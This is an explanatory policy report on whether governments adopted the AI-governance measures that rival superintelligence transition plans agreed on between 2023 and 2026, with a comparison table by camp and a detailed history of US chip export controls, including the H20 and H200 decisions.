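# Did Governments Adopt the Measures That Rival AI Plans Agreed On? 2023–2026

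## The question and how adoption is counted

Since 2023, research groups and individual writers have published transition plans, which are strategies for getting from today's AI to systems far more capable than people. Some of these writers would stop development, some would slow it by treaty, some want the United States to get there first, and some doubt that such a dramatic change is coming. But for the next few years, many of them want much the same measures from governments: public bodies that test advanced models, limits on AI chip exports, disclosure by developers, and better security. Given this agreement, one might expect governments to have adopted the measures readily. The record up to 4 December 2026 can be used to test that expectation, provided that "adopted" is clearly defined.

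Measures often don't fit neatly under "adopted" or "repealed", and either label would be partly wrong for US government testing of AI models in 2025. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set out federal policy on AI safety and much of the work of the new US AI Safety Institute. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office; the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 actions. The institute stayed open. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers.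 Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the core mission would continue under a new name, as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

### Four camps and what they share

The halt camp wants governments to stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until that work can proceed safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to do this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above a set size.

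The negotiated-slowdown camp also wants a deal between Washington and Beijing, but one that sets the pace of AI development. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast.

The national-lead camp holds that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military and economic advantage, so the democracies must reach it before China does. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*.

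The fourth camp treats AI as normal technology. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy at the speed of earlier general-purpose technologies, and they want governments to invest in resilience (the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it) before restricting who may build powerful models.

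The first two camps are similar in that both rely on a verified US–China agreement, but they differ on its purpose. Scher and colleagues contemplate a stop that could last decades, while 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says Plan A's slowdown would still feel faster than any period in human history. Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* sorts the plans differently, into five groups, because he separates an international inspection regime from a joint international project to build the technology, and gives hardening society against attack its own group, whatever one believes about the speed of AI.

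Parikh is also not sure that there are many good intermediate goals that fit every plan, because the value of a policy often depends on the plan behind it. Without such goals, there is less reason to work for small improvements whenever a chance comes up. If he is right, the camps should agree on few things, or only shallowly. Narayanan and Kapoor were more hopeful. They described several groups of "no regret" policies, including transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, on which they thought people with very different beliefs about AI could reach consensus. In November 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with the team behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's forecast of very fast progress. People who expect quite different futures have therefore published at least some points of agreement.

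A measure counts as shared if at least three of the four camps propose it in published plans. Agreement between two camps is not enough, because the halt and slowdown camps fear the same thing and would agree on much anyway. Any three camps must include either people who want to win the race or people who don't believe in it.

Tolerating a measure does not count as asking for it. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls US chip export controls a modest intervention over which reasonable people can disagree. Their earlier essay listed such controls among the nonproliferation policies they argue against, so the later remark should not be counted as support from the normal-technology camp. Plans may also use the same word for different measures. Two plans may both ask for "testing" when one means a laboratory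 that companies can visit voluntarily and the other means a government veto over release. An author who asked for the veto and got the laboratory would have some reason to be dissatisfied.

### The stages of adoption

Five stages keep such outcomes apart.

- Proposed: a government or a legislator has formally put the measure forward.
- Voluntary or announced: a government has committed itself, or companies have agreed to cooperate, but a company that walks away breaks no law.
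- Legally binding: a signed law or a final rule contains the duty, though the day on which it starts may lie ahead.
- In force: the duty applies now.
- Enforced: an authority has used the rule against somebody, with a fine, an order, a refused licence or something of that kind.

In late 2026, government testing before release was at two of these stages, voluntary and proposed. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, an executive order of 2 June 2026 required agencies to draw up a voluntary scheme in which developers could let the government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the order, the scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. On 10 November, two members of the House, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, proposed mandatory testing in the American AI Security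 Act. The bill would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency for a 30-day review, extendable by another 30 days, and would in general make release depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. A headline could fairly describe either measure as the government testing AI models before release, but companies could legally ignore the scheme, and the bill was still in committee.

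A measure's stage depends on the duty it imposes, regardless of the status of the document that contains it. The June order binds the agencies it addresses but not developers, so testing under it counts as voluntary. CAISI is harder to place because it has staff, money and a testing programme, but by the same reasoning it belongs at the second stage as long as companies take part by agreement.

When a law has been signed but its duties do not yet apply, companies have reason to prepare and also time to lobby for a later date or a weaker text. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, with starting dates spread over the following years. In EU usage, the whole act was "in force" well before most of its duties applied. For the fourth stage, only the date on which a duty starts to apply matters.

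Enforcement is the hardest stage to observe. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report one fairly clear instance in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, to its Entity List, along with six other Southeast Asian firms. American exporters need a licence to ship controlled goods to a firm on that list. A listing applies the controls to a named company and harms its business, though it is not a fine. The absence of such a case doesn't show that a rule has failed. Firms often comply because their lawyers tell them to, and a transparency duty that everyone obeys will produce no penalties.

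Two further terms cover measures that were undone or made no progress. A measure is reversed if a government adopted it and later repealed, rescinded or substantially loosened it. Executive Order 14110 is a clear example. Other cases require judgement about whether the loosening was substantial. In December 2025, for example, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, which loosened export controls for one product but left the overall system in place.

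A measure is stalled if a government or a legislator has formally proposed it and nobody has adopted or rejected it. This category is crude because, on 4 December 2026, it includes both the American AI Security Act, which is less than four weeks old, and bills that have waited for years, so each proposal's age has to be given with the label. American bills lapse if they have not passed when a Congress ends. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will then have to start again in a Congress where Democrats, after the November elections, will hold majorities in both chambers.

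### The legal instruments, and who can undo them

Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines an executive order as a directive from the president that requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action. It needs no vote in Congress, but it cannot override a statute, and it can put duties on private companies only where a statute already gives the president that power. The next president can cancel it by signing a new order on the first day in office. Cancelling an order does not automatically undo what agencies have built under it. The January 2025 order required two White House policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. A testing body can therefore outlast the order it was set up under, but nothing protects it in the meantime. Lutnick needed only an announcement to change CAISI's name and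 purpose.

An agency rule is a binding regulation that a department issues under powers Congress has given it. The agency usually publishes a draft, takes comments and then issues a final text with reasons. It must follow the same steps to withdraw the rule, and a court can strike down a withdrawal that lacks good reasons, so undoing an ordinary rule may take a year or more. Congress exempted chip export controls from most of this procedure, so the Commerce Department can tighten or loosen them quickly. On 16 November 2026, for example, it tightened them with an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. It can also change the controls' effect without amending the text, through the licences it grants.

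A statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. It is the most durable of the American instruments because only another statute can repeal it. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would give CAISI that durability by putting it into law for the first time, but it would not guarantee the center's funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year, compared with the $10 million at most that Congress had provided for 2026. A later Congress could still appropriate less than the authorised amount. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment.

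State statutes face the added risk of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Obernolte was also leading a draft with the Democrat Lori Trahan that would have put CAISI into statute and preempted many state AI laws. A single act could therefore adopt one measure and undo several others.

The annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, becomes an ordinary statute once the president signs it. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members attach proposals to it that might never get a vote of their own. The House and the Senate write separate versions and then agree on a common text, and a provision can be dropped at any stage. In October 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a text that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only the Senate Armed Services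 Committee. Lau and colleagues report that on 1 December lawmakers were still circulating language from four chip-export bills for possible inclusion. Undoing a provision takes a new act of Congress, but the next year's defence bill is a convenient place to do it.

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without national legislation. The European Commission proposes it, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must both agree. Any amendment, even one that only postpones a date, must go through the same process, so reversal is slow and public. A code of practice is much less binding. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can sign a code that spells out how to meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, a signatory can withdraw, and officials can revise the code without going back to Parliament. The duties in the regulation apply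 either way, and a company outside the code must show that it meets them by other means.

China has regulated AI mostly through administrative measures, which are binding rules that the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issues alone or jointly with other ministries. The legislature does not vote on them, the courts cannot annul them, and the agencies that issue them can amend or replace them at will. On paper, a Chinese measure is therefore about as easy to undo as an American export rule. But no rival party is waiting to take office and revoke it, and the ease of dropping a rule is a poor guide to whether a government will do so.

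### What it would mean for agreement to predict adoption

Agreement between rival AI plans predicts adoption if governments adopted shared measures more often than unshared ones, and if the agreement was in print before governments made their decisions.

A list of shared measures that became law doesn't by itself show that governments favored them, since governments may have been passing AI laws of every kind. The comparison also needs measures that only one or two camps wanted, and laws that passed though the plans hardly mention them. Governments could have done any number of things that they didn't do, so the result depends somewhat on which proposals are included. It also depends on the stage at which adoption is counted. Shared measures could often be announced but rarely come into force, and a single adoption rate would hide that difference.

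The second half guards against reverse causality, the possibility that plans endorsed a measure because governments had already adopted it or were about to. For example, Scher and colleagues include export controls on AI chips in their treaty of November 2025, but the United States had restricted sales of such chips to China since October 2022. This endorsement cannot have predicted that decision, although it could be relevant to later ones.

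There are reasonable arguments both for and against expecting governments to adopt measures that rival plans agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their first essay that policymakers should prefer policies acceptable to people with a wide range of values. They cited California's AI safety bill, which united opponents who had little else in common. On that account, broad support removes obstacles to adoption. Their 2026 essay is much more pessimistic. They wrote that proponents of the "normal" and "abnormal" views agree on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, but that concrete federal action had yet to follow. They blamed a federal government with too many points at which someone can block a decision. If they are right, agreement among rival plans would make little difference there, but their criticism doesn't cover the states, the EU or China.

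Even a clear positive result would not show why governments adopted the measures. Measures that all three camps can accept tend to be mild, and mild measures place little burden on governments and companies. If governments adopt such measures and plan writers agree on them, agreement and adoption will be correlated whether or not any official has read a plan.

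## What the rival plans agreed on, 2023–2026

Few full transition plans existed in 2023, so the best early record of agreement is a survey of experts, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). It asked what "AGI labs" should do. These are companies that try to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AGI labs, universities and civil society. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of them replied, rating 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

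A majority of the experts supported 49 of the 50 practices, and they disagreed in only 4.5% of all ratings. Seven practices had 98% support, including tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessments before release, and third-party audits of models. The mean score was 1.8 for audits, 1.7 for reporting of safety incidents, and 1.6 for protection against espionage.

Support was lower when a statement gave governments a role. Registering large training runs with a state body scored 1.1, and notifying a state body before releasing a powerful model scored 0.9. On notification, company staff averaged 0.5 and academics 1.5, though with so few respondents the difference was not statistically significant. But Schuett and colleagues hoped the practices would end up in law. In their simple model, companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators write the standards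 into statutes.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the 98%. The researchers chose whom to invite and thought they had probably favoured people they knew. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies. The statements were also abstract, so two people could both support "audits" but disagree about who should audit what. Schuett and colleagues suspected that this abstraction raised agreement, but saw it as an advantage because others could settle the details later. They did not ask respondents for their reasons, or whether they wanted to stop AI development or win a race, so nobody can sort the answers into camps, and comparing the camps requires looking at their plans.

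### What the plans ask governments to do

The first widely read plan was Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. His most pressing demand was for security. In the chapter "Lock Down the Labs," he argued that the leading companies were doing far too little to stop China from stealing their algorithmic secrets and their model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a finished model. He expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence and thought it should. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) takes up the same idea. It draws on a 12-month study of how Washington could set up and secure such a project, and how it might fail, and on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Published safety plans have little place in this kind of plan, because China could read them too.

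*A Narrow Path*, from October 2024, starts from the opposite concern, that superintelligence could cause human extinction. It asks countries to immediately pass laws and create institutions that would keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International bodies would then maintain the arrangement despite rivalry between states, and only after that would scientists try to build very powerful AI under human control. The plan also forbids AI systems that improve other AI systems. It limits this ban to systems that people find through mathematical optimisation, not code that people write. But that describes nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT, so the ban could still be very broad.

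Two more plans followed in March 2025. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposed four measures for preventing smarter-than-human AI:

- Developers would measure and report the total computation they use to train and run their models.
- Governments would set hard caps on that computation, and enforce them by law and through security features built into the chips.
- Developers of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable, which means that they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless.
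- Regulation would depend on risk, and the most capable systems would need extensive guarantees of safety before anyone could develop or deploy them.

Aguirre thought that treaties would be necessary in the long run, but that countries could start with oversight and liability straight away.

The other plan, *Superintelligence Strategy*, came from Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks' center, based its advice to the Trump administration on the plan's three "pillars" of nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. Under nonproliferation, the group asked for robust export controls on AI chips, mandatory technology to verify the chips' location, and stronger enforcement. In the plan, deterrence means that a state seeking dominance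 through superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

*Superintelligence Strategy* belongs to the national-lead camp, though it fits less well than *Situational Awareness* does. It supports preserving American competitiveness and opposes a moratorium, but argues that racing for a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke retaliation. It also criticises a hands-off strategy in which the government would not even require companies to test whether their models could help somebody build weapons.

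In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay argues that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no suitable record of past events and no precise model to calculate from. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore look for policies that would still be useful if their own view of AI turned out to be wrong. Besides the transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection mentioned earlier, the essay recommends more technical expertise in government, legal protection for outside researchers, early warning systems, and funding for research into how people actually misuse AI.

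They object to requiring a licence to build certain models, partly because they think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also recommend measures that the halt camp would presumably find alarming, such as promoting competition through the open release of models. They admit that this policy could make a superintelligence harder to control, but would still pursue the policy cautiously for now.

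### Two plans for a deal with China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement of 18 November 2025 has the most exact limits of all the plans. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation.

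To verify the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and inspect how owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Because better software could also improve AI, the agreement would restrict some research into algorithms.

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force companies to be more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that each could audit.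 The two governments would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities step by step, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the Plan A scenario, would make almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs public immediately. The plan argues mainly that this would help governments and companies make better decisions, and also that it would make it harder for either to abuse its power. Scher and colleagues would restrict much of this research instead of publishing it, and Aschenbrenner would keep it from China.

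Plan A needs a president willing to make the deal, and it puts the chance of that deal, or something like it, at only 5–20%. The summary accompanying an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, lists more modest measures that policy specialists could pursue now: limits on companies' computing budgets, "enforcing or repealing export controls," chip tracking, whistleblower protection and more AI expertise in government (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). A budget limit could, for example, require a company to use 80% of its computation to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so a slower United States would slow China too.

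### What the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology endorse together

Before Plan A appeared, its lead authors had agreed on several policies with Narayanan and Kapoor. Their joint article grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find hardly any. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then wrote a first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views.

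The article in Asterisk calls for governments to require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures. It also calls for independent auditors to examine systems regularly during training and again at the end, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and legal safe harbours for independent safety researchers. Information about capabilities, safety incidents and evaluation results should reach the public quickly, partly because its authors all think a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous.

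The plans also agree that governments must build up their own expertise and can help evaluate models, especially where national security is at stake. There is also some agreement that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave in line with people's values and expectations, and that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

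Kokotajlo and his colleagues think AI will more likely than not match top human experts at virtually everything within about a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. If both groups want independent audits, the case for audits does not depend on either forecast. This is stronger evidence of agreement than the 2023 survey, because the two groups disagree publicly and negotiated the wording themselves.

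But the article leaves out every measure that would directly restrict who can build AI. It does not mention chip controls, licensing, compute thresholds or a cap on training, and it does not discuss the security of model weights. On audits, Narayanan and Kapoor don't say who would pay the auditors or what would happen if a model failed. The second question is likely to be contentious, because an audit that can block a release works much like a licence, which they oppose.

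### Deciding a row: chip export controls

Comparing the camps requires marking whether each one asks for, opposes or is silent on each measure. Chip export controls are a useful example because several of the marks are debatable.

The national-lead camp calls for export controls, which Hendrycks and his co-authors made part of their first pillar in March 2025.

The halt camp asked for export controls on chips in November 2025. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts exports to keep chips from leaving the monitored system, and China would help run the controls. The national-lead camp instead wants the controls so that China has fewer chips than the United States. Under both camps' plans, a government decides which foreign buyers may have advanced chips.

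The negotiated-slowdown camp's position on export controls is harder to classify. The phrase "enforcing or repealing" export controls is not a request for the present American ones, since it could just as well mean that Washington should trade them away. Plan A itself, however, would allow manufacturers anywhere in the world to sell chips only to licensed customers, with inspectors from both countries checking compliance. Alexander describes this as a tighter version of something that already exists. Such a system could not work if anyone could export chips freely. The camp therefore counts as asking for export controls from July 2026, on the rule that a plan that asks for a stronger measure also asks for whatever that measure requires. If "export controls" must mean American controls against China, the mark would be "silent."

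The normal-technology camp opposes chip controls because it opposes nonproliferation, or limiting the number of actors who can obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread, that the cost of training is insignificant for a state, and that enforcement would have to become ever harsher as costs fell. They add that a society that relied on such limits would be badly prepared if someone leaked a model's weights. They allow for "limited exceptions" but did not name chip controls as one. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote more mildly about chip controls but did not call for them, and they still described nonproliferation as brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint.

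Three camps want governments to know where the chips are, whatever they think about who should have them. Hendrycks' group asked for compulsory location checks in 2025, Scher and colleagues for tracking in November 2025, and Plan A for the same in July 2026. Chip tracking therefore has a separate row in the table.

### The measures and the camps

The dates in the table show when a camp first took the position in one of these plans or in the joint article. The joint article counts for the negotiated-slowdown camp as well as the normal-technology camp, because Kokotajlo's team wrote both the article and Plan A. "Silent" means that a measure is not among a camp's main requests, even if a plan mentions it in passing in an appendix.

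| Measure | Halt | Negotiated slowdown | National lead | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing body | Asks for, March 2025 | Asks for, November 2025 | Silent | Asks for, November 2025 |
| Chip export controls | Asks for, November 2025 | Asks for, July 2026 | Asks for, March 2025 | Opposes, April 2025 |
| Chip location tracking | Asks for, November 2025 | Asks for, July 2026 | Asks for, March 2025 | Silent |
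| Published safety plans | Silent | Asks for, November 2025 | Silent | Asks for, April 2025 |
| Incident reporting | Silent | Asks for, November 2025 | Silent | Asks for, April 2025 |
| Independent audits | Silent | Asks for, November 2025 | Silent | Asks for, November 2025 |
| Whistleblower protection | Silent | Asks for, November 2025 | Asks for, undated | Asks for, April 2025 |
| Security of model weights | Silent | Asks for, July 2026 | Asks for, June 2024 | Silent |
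| Compute thresholds | Asks for, March 2025 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Licensing | Asks for, March 2025 | Asks for, July 2026 | Silent | Opposes, April 2025 |
| Halt or cap on training | Asks for, October 2024 | Asks for, July 2026 | Opposes, June 2024 | Opposes, April 2025 |

Several of these marks required judgment. Aguirre asks for safety guarantees before development and deployment, which a regulator could not judge without some way to examine models, though he does not ask for a laboratory like CAISI. Hendrycks and his co-authors seem to favour compulsory tests for weapons risks, but companies or private laboratories could run them, so the national-lead camp is still marked as silent on a public testing body.

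Scher and colleagues count on whistleblowers to help find hidden chips. But they also list many other methods, from monitoring power consumption to inspections, so their scheme could work without new legal protection for whistleblowers. The national-lead mark in that row is the weakest "asks for" in the table, because it comes from an undated list of policies that CAIS Action Fund supports and not from *Superintelligence Strategy*.

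The agreement in the security row covers only the AI systems' weights, not their algorithms. Plan A would keep the systems in data centres with connections so slow that copying out the weights would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. But it would publish the algorithms, which Aschenbrenner considered at least as important to protect as the weights.

Plan A has no mark for compute thresholds because its computing budget limits the share of a company's computation that goes to research, whereas a threshold attaches duties to any training run above a certain size. Narayanan and Kapoor do not discuss the halt camp's proposals at length. But they argue that monitoring the data centres where companies train models will become impractical as costs fall, and no government could enforce a cap on training without monitoring them.

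### Which measures count as shared

Four measures have the support of at least three camps. Government testing bodies qualify from November 2025, when the joint article added the support of two more camps to Aguirre's request. Chip location tracking qualifies from July 2026. It is the clearest case because the three supporting camps ask for roughly the same thing and the fourth has not objected. Chip export controls qualify from the same month, although the normal-technology camp opposes them. Whistleblower protection qualifies no earlier than November 2025, and only if the CAIS Action Fund's list is counted as a plan.

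Two camps ask for published safety plans, incident reporting and independent audits, one short of the threshold. This is perhaps surprising, because these are the measures people most often describe as common ground. The two camps have very different expectations, so their agreement is more impressive than the count suggests. But the halt camp's main requests are about whether companies may build a system at all, and the national-lead camp's are about what China can obtain.

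The result also depends on which plans are compared. Scher and colleagues put an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in the same group as *Situational Awareness*, so the national-lead camp extends beyond the plans in the table. If even one other plan from that camp included publishing safety plans, that would count as a shared measure.

Writers outside the four camps have reached similar conclusions about transparency. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed 23 measures that should be worthwhile even if AI never automates its own research, including laws on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting rules and whistleblower protection as soon as possible, on the grounds that neither would significantly hinder innovation. These proposals can't supply the missing camp, since neither is a plan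 to halt AI or to win a race, but they suggest that transparency appeals to people trying to prepare for several possible futures.

The remaining measures have narrower support. Licensing, a cap on training and security of model weights are each supported by two camps, but licensing and the cap also face opposition. Only the halt camp asks for compute thresholds.

No measure had the support of three camps before November 2025. Earlier government decisions can be compared only with what individual camps had already requested. For decisions before June 2024, almost the only source is the 2023 survey, whose respondents mostly said what companies should do.

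## Chip export controls, 2022–2026

The US government adopted chip export controls in October 2022, before any of the plans appeared, making them the oldest measure in the table. By November 2025, both the national-lead camp and the halt camp had published calls for them. The Trump administration loosened the controls in December 2025.

### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need a licence to be shipped to a given country, mostly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules extend to foreign goods produced with American technology, so they also cover chips that American companies design but have made in Taiwan.

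Whether an AI chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main limit for China is 4,800. A second limit, on performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area), is meant to stop companies from getting around the first by selling several small chips that together do the work of a large one.

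An export that requires a licence can still go ahead if BIS approves it. Under a "presumption of denial," BIS refuses nearly every application, while under "case-by-case" review it may approve or refuse.

The Entity List restricts sales to named buyers, so a listed company can try to buy through an unlisted affiliate. In 2025 the US government wrote a rule to cover the affiliates of listed Chinese companies. Trump then agreed to suspend the rule for a year, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the newsletter amuse on X, which approves of using export rules in negotiations.

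All these restrictions apply when someone moves a chip. A Chinese developer can instead rent time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, send data and instructions over the internet, and get back a trained model without importing anything. For many purposes, renting the chips is as good as owning them.

### From the first rule to the AI Diffusion Rule

In 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its best chips to China. The reason, according to a company filing quoted in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*, was that the chips might go to a "military end user." The general rule followed on 7 October 2022. It restricted chips that exceeded both a limit on processing performance and a limit on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data connection and sold the resulting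 chips in China as the A800 and H800.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and added the density test, bringing both of these chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, the H100 is between 3.3 and 6.7 times as fast as the H20 on the number formats used for AI. The H20 still sold very well because it outperformed most chips that Chinese companies could make in volume and because their engineers preferred Nvidia's software.

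A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, BIS issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Kharon, a firm that tracks sanctions and trade risks, described it as a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. The rule also added a control on exporting the private weights of certain advanced models, according to its abstract in the Federal Register. At that point none of the plans in the table had called for chip export controls.

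Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Framework. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told his staff not to enforce it. Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) notes that the department promised a formal notice and a replacement. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia had opposed the rule since it was announced. The administration kept its controls on China, and when it announced the rescission it also issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export rules.

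The formal rescission took another 18 months. BIS repealed the rule through an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The repeal also removed the control on model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule had become legally binding in January 2025, with duties due to start in May, but the department never enforced them. The worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations until the repeal, though officials had orders to ignore it.

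### The H20 and H200 decisions

The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, then signalled in July that it would allow sales again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials argued that Chinese companies could already get chips as good as the H20 or better, according to Shorouk News' *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين*. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, argued in a letter to Lutnick that this was the wrong comparison, because the H20 was far better than any chip China could make at scale, especially in memory. He wanted a standard that would stay just ahead of what Chinese factories could produce, instead of fixed limits.

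In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so its TPP is more than three times the limit and more than six times that of the H20. Trump said the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips and so keep American companies ahead, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). The announcement broke with the policy of Biden and of Trump's first administration. In January 2026, Commerce formalized the change by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

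The Commerce Department had promised strict conditions. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* describes a House committee's December 2026 summary of testimony on how the department drafted them. Commerce showed the proposed conditions to Nvidia, which asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese customers for comments. At Kessler's request, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then joined a call with government agencies to present the Chinese companies' position. The prospective buyers evidently had a chance to comment on the safeguards against them, though it isn't clear whether the department accepted any of their changes.

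### Chips requested, approved and shipped

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released normally confidential licensing records. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Nvidia and AMD asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, by 11 May, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). Tencent had approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it associates with the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips.

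Readers could misread Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* to mean that the chips had gone to China, though the article adds that nobody knew how many had. A former official quoted in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* also spoke as if the Chinese companies had received the chips.

Reports about H200 deliveries to China seem to conflict mostly because they describe different months. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February 2026. Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July, Kessler told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few. In August, Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products, and said its revenue from selling chips to Chinese data centres was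 near zero. In November, it announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

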